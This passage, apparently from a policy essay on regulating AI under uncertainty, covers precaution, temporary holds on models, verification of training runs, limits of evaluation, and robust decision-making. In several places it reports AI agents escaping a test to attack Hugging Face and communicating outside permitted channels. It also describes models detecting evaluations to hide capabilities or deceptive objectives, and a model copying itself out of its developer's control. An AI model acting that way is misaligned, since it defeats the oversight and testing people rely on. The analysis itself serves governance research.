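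The three-part test for public measures helps only a little. A delay is suitable if the company will use the time to find and fix dangers, but much less so if customers can get the same abilities from a rival, which was the main doubt about the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. To meet the necessity test, officials should look for a less burdensome measure, such as a release limited to vetted users. Suppose a limited release costs $100 million and gives half the protection of a full delay. It is worth its cost if the full delay would cut the probability of harm by more than 0.2 percentage points. The full delay costs another $900 million for the other half of the protection, which is worth paying only if the delay would cut the probability by more than 1.8 points. The limited release is cheaper and makes sense over more of the range of expert estimates, although experts at either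 end of that range would still disagree with officials who chose it.

Courts tend to leave this kind of balance to officials. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disagreed about whether this use of the drug made human infections harder to treat. The judges said that authorities may act before they have full proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator could probably defend delaying a model on that basis if testers had found real signs of danger in it. A worry about what the next model might do, without such evidence, looks closer to a purely hypothetical risk.

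### The precautionary principle

Some people would apply the precautionary principle here instead of calculating further. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. Few people object to this, but it doesn't specify how much a regulator should spend. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

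In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. For example, releasing an AI model might help criminals attack a hospital. Delaying it might leave the hospital without a tool for finding its security flaws, and a limited release carries some of both risks. A principle that bans anything not proven safe would ban all three. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar ones. He did accept a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes.

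The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that decision-makers should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only under certain conditions.

- They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
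- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic, which excludes far-fetched ones.

This version can guide a choice because its conditions often distinguish between options. Delaying a single model for a few months may satisfy them if testers have found a real danger and society loses little by waiting. A permanent ban on better models is much harder to justify this way, since many people care a great deal about the medicines and other benefits they might lose. Preventive sabotage, though meant as a precaution, is the hardest to justify because it could itself lead to an unacceptable outcome, a war between nuclear powers.

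The weakest part of Gardiner's principle is its condition about realism. Deciding which outcomes are realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability, and experts disagree about that. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may regard its dangers as far-fetched, while someone who expects it within two years will not. The principle is therefore most useful when people agree that a disaster is possible and disagree only about how likely it is.

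### Temporary measures while learning

A regulator choosing now between releasing a model and delaying it for a year must rely on existing estimates. It could instead hold the model for a month, test it, and then choose. Suppose a year's delay would cost $1 billion, including $80 million for the first month. For simplicity, suppose also that a full year's delay would reduce the probability of loss by either 10 percentage points, as the pessimists believe, or only 0.01 percentage points, as the optimists believe.

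If officials must decide immediately, the year's delay is justified only if they think the pessimists have at least a 10 percent chance of being right. If a month of tests would reveal the truth, a one-month delay is justified at a chance of about 0.9 percent, or about 1.8 percent if the tests miss the danger half the time. Officials who would never agree on the year's delay might therefore all accept the month.

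Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An order to hold an AI model could follow the same pattern, with an end date and a list of tests the company must run. It would also list the results that would justify an extension, so that officials could not renew it merely because they were still worried.

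Such holds have real drawbacks. A company never recovers the lost month, and a competitor may use it to catch up. Governments also tend to renew temporary powers. Twelve one-month holds in a row are as burdensome as the year's delay, and officials may have learned nothing from the tests. A short hold is still preferable to release when the model is open-weight, because a regulator can end a hold at any time but nobody can recall the weights once they are out.

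A temporary measure is supposed to help a government learn more about a threat, but using force can leave it knowing less. The strikes of June 2025 ended international inspectors' access to Iran's declared nuclear sites, and Opinio Juris reported that September that inspectors could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A government that wrecked a rival's data centre might similarly learn less about what the rival built next, since the rival would have good reason to hide it.

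The timing of a hold matters as much as its length. Engineers can use a hold before training to improve the containment of their tests, but testers can't examine the model until it has been trained. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test of trained models, so a regulator who orders a company to test a model also has to check that the company can do it safely.

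## Verification: checking limits on something that cannot be counted

A government that agrees to limit its AI companies will want to know whether other governments are limiting theirs. Verification makes one party more confident that another is complying, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), but it never provides certainty.

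- What do the inspectors observe?
- How likely are they to detect a violation, and will they detect it early enough for the other side to respond?
- How much doubt will the parties tolerate?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measures nuclear material to check whether a "significant quantity" is missing. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, and inspectors aim to detect its loss within about a month if the plutonium is in a form that a bomb-maker could use quickly. They tolerate more doubt about smaller amounts.

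AI capabilities, such as the ability to break into a power company's network, have no unit that inspectors can count. Most proposals therefore have inspectors measure the chips and computation that go into a model, or test the model once it exists.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

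Scientific work did narrow the dispute. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference where experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect an atmospheric test as small as one kiloton, and nine out of ten underground tests of five kilotons or more. American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

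Suppose inspectors chose among those 100 at random and always recognised a test site when they visited one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have improved these odds by going to the most suspicious places, but they might also have missed the evidence there. Seven inspections are clearly better than three against a long series of tests, but neither number offers much against a single test. The right number of inspections therefore depends on how many secret tests it would take to harm American security, which seismologists could not determine.

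American politicians disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an "imperfect" system because it would still discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would run a greater risk without the treaty than with it.

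The two governments came closer to agreement than is usually thought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. The United States later came down to seven. An April 1963 press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new Western offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. That left a gap of about one inspection a year, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

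Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that he had been reluctant to let inspectors in partly because they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would give notice of their largest training runs, so that a rival's breakthrough would come as less of a surprise. Neither country would have to limit its AI. The agreement would work in six steps.

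1. The two governments agree on a list of covered chips and on an amount of computation above which a training run counts as large.
2. A developer planning a run above that amount on covered chips declares it in advance. An undeclared or unmonitored run of that size breaks the agreement.
3. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
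4. A technical secretariat run by both governments receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
5. If something doesn't add up, the secretariat asks for managed access, a visit with agreed limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state may cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors choose only a sample of buildings.
6. The governments have already agreed what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

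Comparing the records with the inventories is a form of accounting, and small errors at several sites can add up to a large undeclared model. Take a data centre with 40,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 chip achieves in practice. In 90 days the site can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the records could be wrong by 10 percent without anyone noticing, a cheat could hide 1.2 × 10²⁵ of them. If engineers can split one training run among eight such sites, they could hide a run of about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law.

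The secretariat also has to be quick. Suppose it receives records monthly and needs six weeks to negotiate a visit. A developer that starts cheating just after one report could be 72 days into a 90-day run before an inspector arrives. Daley points out that finding a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He would therefore have chips report during training and inspectors follow up challenges quickly.

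This accounting would miss a hidden data centre. The parties would have to find it from chip sales, power use, satellite images or informants, and they would need help from the other countries that host chips. Daley acknowledges that his two-country version leaves this out. He also assumes that both governments want the bargain. A leader that expects a small advantage to become permanent has little reason to give notice, whatever monitoring system is in place.

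### Transparency and security

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors illustrates a general problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state needs enough access to its rival to know whether the rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to check compliance and still safe for the rival, and sometimes no such level exists.

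*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisations that protected his regime. This trade-off between inspection and secrecy is weaker when spies have already learned whatever an inspector might notice. It is strongest when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. Daley cites research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

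AI data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. But the same cluster may run a shopping assistant in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. To check a training run, inspectors might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could also work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

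Daley's own claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A state worried about spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first state's worry about spying.

AI may speed up this cycle because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from seemingly harmless records. For example, a list of the hours when chips were busy could show how often a laboratory runs experiments when combined with job advertisements, satellite images and power bills. A rival can also store the list and analyse it in five years with a much better model, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems might infer.

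The argument is plausible, but no country has yet inspected another's AI, so Daley's evidence comes almost entirely from nuclear weapons. Better verification sometimes helped there too. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of checking missiles with making agreements possible late in the Cold War, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to a forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did similar work in Utah. The x-rays let inspectors check for banned missiles without seeing how the factory made its missiles.

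Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. The equipment should show whether a laboratory complied while collecting little else, and the laboratory should be able to check what the equipment collected. He thinks nobody has proved that this can be done against a determined state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of other information, but only in six limited verification tasks, not across an entire treaty.

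### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for combining methods, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. Under this plan, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large amounts of computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses at either known or hidden data centres. To do this, states could build six largely independent layers of checks.

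| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip has done | States may not trust the chip's suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on network cables | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with declared work | Analysts still have unsolved technical problems and need trusted computers |
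| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Layers help because a cheater has to defeat all of them. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and they work independently, six layers catch it about 98 percent of the time. But the layers may not be independent. A government that runs a secret project with a few dozen loyal engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and may weaken foreign intelligence as well. If those three succeed or fail together, they count as one layer, and the combined chance falls to about 94 percent. The drop is larger for a hidden site, because nobody can put a tap or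 a power meter in a building they haven't found. If detection there depends mainly on those three layers, the chance of catching a violation falls from about 88 percent when they are independent to 50 percent when they succeed or fail together.

The human layers could start fairly soon. For the technical ones, Baker and colleagues list a good deal of missing equipment and software.

- Chip designers need open, heavily tested security features, and the leading manufacturers need to adopt them.
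- Engineers need to make or find suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases for servers.
- Programmers need a way to tell from captured data that a cluster did only the work its owner declared, and to recognise records that a cheat has faked.
- Governments need small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

Until there is substantial progress on this list, Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers.

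### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues propose a way to reduce the conflict between transparency and security. While a company trains a model, equipment in its data centre calculates a hash of the code and data. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the original, but does not reveal what the original contains. The company gives the hashes to the inspectors and keeps the data.

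Later the company takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that the company has brought the real data, then run programs that both sides have examined and report only whether the company followed the rules. The inspectors can keep their tests secret too. This matters when testing whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon, because the questions may themselves be dangerous, and a company that knew them could train its model to pass.

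Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think taps and other devices outside the chips might take only months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take years. A finished advanced chip is also nearly impossible to inspect completely without destroying it. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years, because armies will not want foreigners examining their weapons.

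Some of the simpler technology already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the participants inspected a program together and ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. It relied on methods such as confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip is using it. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

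Stronger versions are mostly still designs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would tap every cable carrying information into or out of a data centre and block hidden channels, such as messages encoded in the timing of signals. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, which many governments could fund. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between commercial security and what a treaty needs is substantial but narrowing. It reports no prototype of a system in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run before it starts.

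### Lessons from nuclear inspection

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates the IAEA's work from arms control, though writers on AI often treat both as one thing called "nuclear verification". The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. Under an arms control treaty, states check whether their rivals are keeping a particular bargain, sometimes through very intrusive visits and sometimes entirely from a distance. Checking that commercial data centres do no military work would resemble the IAEA's task. Daley's agreement is closer to arms control because it creates a specific duty between two rivals.

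Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same for AI. They advise governments not to plan around the worst case. The test-ban talks show why, since Senate critics could always imagine one more way to hide a test, such as exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Daley notes that this effect was real, but that its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the digging. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat. Someone will make similar assumptions when warning about hidden AI clusters. Some of those warnings will be correct, so the parties need an agreed way to test them.

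They also stress definitions, which would cause a lot of trouble in an AI agreement. A "training run" might or might not include further training after the main training, or the computation another model used to generate the training data. A company could stay under a threshold by choosing the narrower definition.

They also advise starting the technical work before politicians are ready for a treaty. American and Soviet scientists took part in joint verification experiments at nuclear test sites in 1988. Daley describes an international Group of Scientific Experts that spent two decades developing methods for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks there will not be two decades to do the same for AI, and suggests short rounds of joint testing that governments can revise as they learn.

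The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, regards this approach as a category error because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a kind of weapon. It argues that countries compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for such competition. This is a fair objection to any treaty that tries to count AI capabilities as if they were warheads. It is less damaging to Daley's proposal, because chips and electricity can be counted and his agreement would limit neither. The harder question is whether the amount of computation will remain a useful indicator of what a model can do.

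### Computation as a proxy for capability

Officials can apply a compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations or California's 10²⁶, before a model exists. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is slightly less than a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

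If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed after t years is the original amount divided by 3ᵗ. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁶ operations and uses the same chips as the earlier example.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 400 |

After two years the same capability needs barely more compute than the EU's threshold, and soon afterwards it needs less. After four years it needs only a few hundred chips, and better chips would reduce the number further. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would no longer reliably cover a model that had been at the frontier four years earlier.

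The speed of this erosion is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the computation needed could fall tenfold in less than a year and a half or in nearly four years. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a threshold might stay effective against small projects for longer than the table suggests. But the accelerating fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 may mean that methods are now improving faster than they did before 2023, although larger training runs could also explain some of it.

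Governments could lower the threshold every year to track the original capability. After four years, however, it would cover clusters that many universities and medium-sized companies own, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch. If governments left the threshold alone, they would still get notice of the newest and largest models, but the rule would stop covering abilities that had seemed dangerous enough to regulate when they first appeared.

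Training computation also does not reflect improvements made after training. Daley mentions models that gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. He therefore defends a compute threshold only as a temporary warning sign, and expects an agreement would have to change what it monitors.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a more direct remedy, in which inspectors look for restricted research as well as large runs. A cheat might develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and then use it on a large monitored one, because the large one has most of the computing power. Inspectors could catch this by reviewing the code and data at the monitored site for unfamiliar methods. But a developer's methods are among its most valuable secrets, so this check would make companies and governments much more nervous about inspection.

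### What a clean test result means

Inspectors could instead test the finished model. Tests are good at showing that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a practice network even once, that shows it can. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better setup or might have concealed what it can do.

Statistics can put a limit on some of this doubt. Suppose a model fails in some dangerous way with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For 300 trials,

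(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If testers run n trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure put the limit at about 1 percent. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

A limit of 1 percent is not very reassuring for a product with many users, since a million uses at that rate would produce 10,000 failures. A model that fails once in a thousand uses has a 74 percent chance of passing all 300 trials.

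The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers sampled polite questions in English, they have learned almost nothing about how the model responds to a criminal who spends a week trying to trick it in another language. An attacker searches for the rare input that works, so the average failure rate may hardly matter.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. If a model recognises every test, running 30,000 trials instead of 300 will not make the results less misleading.

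### Whether tests can support what laws require

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) uses this to argue against current regulation. It examines 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law.

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited catastrophic capabilities.
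2. Companies mostly supply behavioural evidence, meaning records of what the model did in tests.
3. A model that hides a dangerous objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
4. Behavioural evidence therefore cannot show that the objective is absent, however good the tests are.

Step 3 is central to the argument. It is hard to dispute for a model that can reliably recognise a test, but too strong for a model that recognises tests only sometimes. Such a model, if deceptive, will give itself away in some trials, so a clean record is still some evidence against deception. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular skill.

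The first step is more doubtful as a reading of the law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's law also relies on published frameworks and reports. Neither law explicitly requires proof that hidden objectives are absent, and an official can check whether a company ran a test or published a document. Seth and Sankarapu separate what satisfies a law from what an independent expert could confirm, and their criticism concerns the second. A regulator makes the mistake they describe by treating a compliant company's model as proven safe.

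Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that reads the numbers passing through a model and estimates, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, a regulator would have to handle many false alarms. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 97 percent of them would flag about 1,100 answers in every 100,000, and only 97 of those would be deceptive. A probe trained on known kinds of deception might also miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not mature enough to settle the matter. Independent testers also usually lack the access to a model that these methods require.

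Daley's history suggests a different answer, although he was not replying to them. Verification has never proved that something is absent. The governments that negotiated the test ban knew some small underground explosions would escape detection, and they argued about how many to tolerate. A regulator can likewise accept some doubt about an AI model if the possible harm is limited and someone would notice trouble early enough to act.

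This works well when people can estimate the doubt. In 1958 the experts estimated that their network would miss about one in ten underground tests above five kilotons, so generals could consider what a country might gain from those tests. Testers can similarly estimate a model's failure rate under stated conditions. But nobody knows the chance that current tests would find a hidden objective, so a government has no figure to accept or reject. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is therefore stronger for loss of control than for ordinary capabilities.

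Lawmakers could deal with part of the problem by asking for narrower claims. For example, a developer might have to show that skilled testers with a stated budget and full access to the model failed to get useful help with a specified kind of cyberattack. Another team can repeat that test, and the regulator can require a new one when better tools appear or the developer lets the model reason for longer. For a property that no test can yet measure, the regulator would have to limit where the model runs and what it can access. Inspectors can check those limits without knowing the model's goals.

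## Planning methods that do not depend on a forecast

Water planners faced a similar problem long before AI regulators did. They had to decide whether to build a reservoir without knowing how much rain the region would get in 2050. The usual approach, which planners call "predict-then-act", starts from agreed probabilities and selects the policy with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty the parties never agree on the probabilities, so they cannot go on to compare policies. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts start from the policies and look for the futures in which each one would fail. People can often agree on which futures those are even if they disagree about how likely they are.

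### Robust decision-making step by step

1. The people affected by a decision list their aims, the policies they could adopt and the facts they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, usually on a computer. They use the model to work out the consequences of each set of assumptions, and nobody treats its output as a forecast.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. A rule that testers must examine every model before release might fail in nearly all the futures where the harm starts inside the laboratory.
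4. They revise the policies to deal with those failures and run them again.
5. They attach signposts, which are trends or events to watch, and prepare a response to each. A signpost with a response agreed in advance is a trigger.

The aim is a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is best in none of them.

In an early application, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together and neither, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. They searched for the most varied set of futures that still reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, and found 1,611. Mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. The combination of tax and subsidy performed well under two definitions of robustness.

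AI planners would struggle to copy this. The climate researchers could discard any future that didn't fit fifty years of data, but AI planners have no comparable record of capabilities turning into harm. They therefore have to rely more on written scenarios and judgement, which makes it easier to leave something out.

### Three policies in three futures

In a simple example, a government chooses between racing to build the most capable AI, spending the money on resilience (defences, backups and recovery), and strictly capping training. AI may then improve gradually, unevenly or abruptly. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better for the country.

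| Policy | Gradual | Uneven | Abrupt | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 2 | −10 | 7.8 | −10 | 15 |
| Resilience | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Strict cap | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.45 | 2 | 8 |

The expected values assume probabilities of 80 percent for gradual progress, 15 percent for uneven progress and 5 percent for abrupt progress. Racing therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 7.8, the highest of the three options.

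Maximin, the rule in Gardiner's precautionary principle, selects the cap because its worst score is 2, while the other policies' worst scores are 0 and −10. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best available score in the same future. If progress is abrupt, racing scores −10 and the cap scores 5, so racing has a regret of 15. Minimax regret selects resilience, the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Three ministers who accept every number in the table can therefore choose three different policies if they use different decision rules.

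None of the rules is clearly right. Expected value requires probabilities that nobody agrees on, but rough estimates can be enough. If the relative odds of gradual and uneven progress stay fixed, racing is best while the chance of abrupt progress is below about 16 percent, resilience is best from there to about 48 percent, and the cap is best above that. Two experts who put the chance at 20 and 40 percent should therefore both choose resilience, even though their estimates differ by a factor of two.

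Maximin compares policies only by their worst scores, so it would favour the cap even if resilience scored 100 in the other two futures. Minimax regret has the odder defect that adding an option nobody would choose can change which policy it favours. A fourth policy, a total halt to AI development, might score −5, −2 and 12. Its largest regret is 15, so nobody would choose it under this rule. But adding it raises the best score in the abrupt future to 12, which raises the largest regret of resilience to 12 and leaves that of the cap at 8. Under this rule, the government should then switch from resilience to the cap.

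The definition of "robust" doesn't settle the choice either, because it depends on what counts as an acceptable result. Only resilience keeps regret at 5 or less in all three futures, while only the cap scores at least 2 in all of them.

The choice depends on the scores as much as on the rule. Someone who thinks backups and better software would be nearly useless against an abrupt leap might score resilience at −5 in that future. The largest regret for resilience would then be 10, and minimax regret would favour the cap. I suspect most real disputes would be about scores like this one.

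Robust decision-making is more useful for revising policies than for choosing from a fixed list. Resilience fails in the abrupt future, so suppose the government adds a prepared legal power to stop training runs. This power lowers the score by 1 point in every future but adds 4 if progress is abrupt, so the revised policy scores 6, 5 and 3. Its worst score is 3 and its largest regret is 4, so it beats all three original policies under both maximin and minimax regret. Racing still has the higher expected value at the original probabilities.

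The improvement depends on officials noticing abrupt progress in time. If they miss it, the policy has the downsides of the power without the benefit, and it scores −1. The revised policy's average score in the abrupt future exceeds the cap's worst score only if officials catch the warning more than three times in four.

Working through futures in this way makes proportionality depend less on a single estimate of the danger. An official can defend a measure by showing that its burden is acceptable across the range of estimates, though a judge would still have to decide what counts as acceptable.

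### Triggers and if-then commitments

AI companies already use a simple form of trigger called an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a specific action if a model gains a specific capability. For example, it might promise to withhold any model that gives real help with building a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a stated test. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. People who doubt that a model will ever reach the threshold can agree to the same commitment as people who expect one to, because the doubters don't expect to have to act on it.

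*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how three developers use such commitments. Anthropic moves a model to a higher "AI Safety Level" when tests show that it has certain abilities. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind watches for "Critical Capability Levels". Under these policies, the companies commit to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. The policies also specify who makes the decision and what documents are required.

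These commitments make proportionality less of a problem in an emergency, because the parties have already decided that Y is a fair response to X. They also make verification more necessary, because someone has to establish that X has happened.

A model may cross a trigger without anyone noticing. Developers' published thresholds differ, and Mengesha and colleagues say outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also hide its abilities. Other dangers do not fit neatly into any one category. Mengesha gives two examples: a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

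Organizations need to agree in advance how they will respond to a warning sign. OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026 and advised that the run did not need to stop. A rule requiring an immediate halt whenever agents communicate outside their permitted channels would have required them to stop it, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies can also move their triggers. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals. Anthropic published that change, and its reason is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses business and may not make anyone safer. But the change makes the commitment weakest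 in a close race, when the public would most want it. A developer could move a trigger much less visibly by changing the test used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody can say exactly which ability makes a model too dangerous to release.

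Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating their triggers, their actions and the resources they had set aside. The filings would be dated, so a company could not change its trigger unnoticed. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. With the plans on file, a hospital and a cloud company could see beforehand that each was relying on the other to act first. The registry would do little about a model crossing a trigger without anyone noticing.

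Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They would use indicators mainly to prompt a review of the plan. Their examples include an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

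They would also match each policy to the evidence it needs. Before a model is released, security measures should respond to what it can demonstrably do. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, provided the government has already built the programmes to deliver it.

Their caution is reasonable for large decisions such as national limits on training, but less so for a test that is going wrong on a Saturday night, where an automatic response can be small and temporary. Staff stop the run at once and managers decide on Monday whether to restart it, so a false alarm wastes only a weekend of computing.

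### Planning by capability

Governments can prepare for surprises by working out which capabilities they would need, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. For example, a navy might list "move 5,000 troops by sea" and check how many possible wars would require it.

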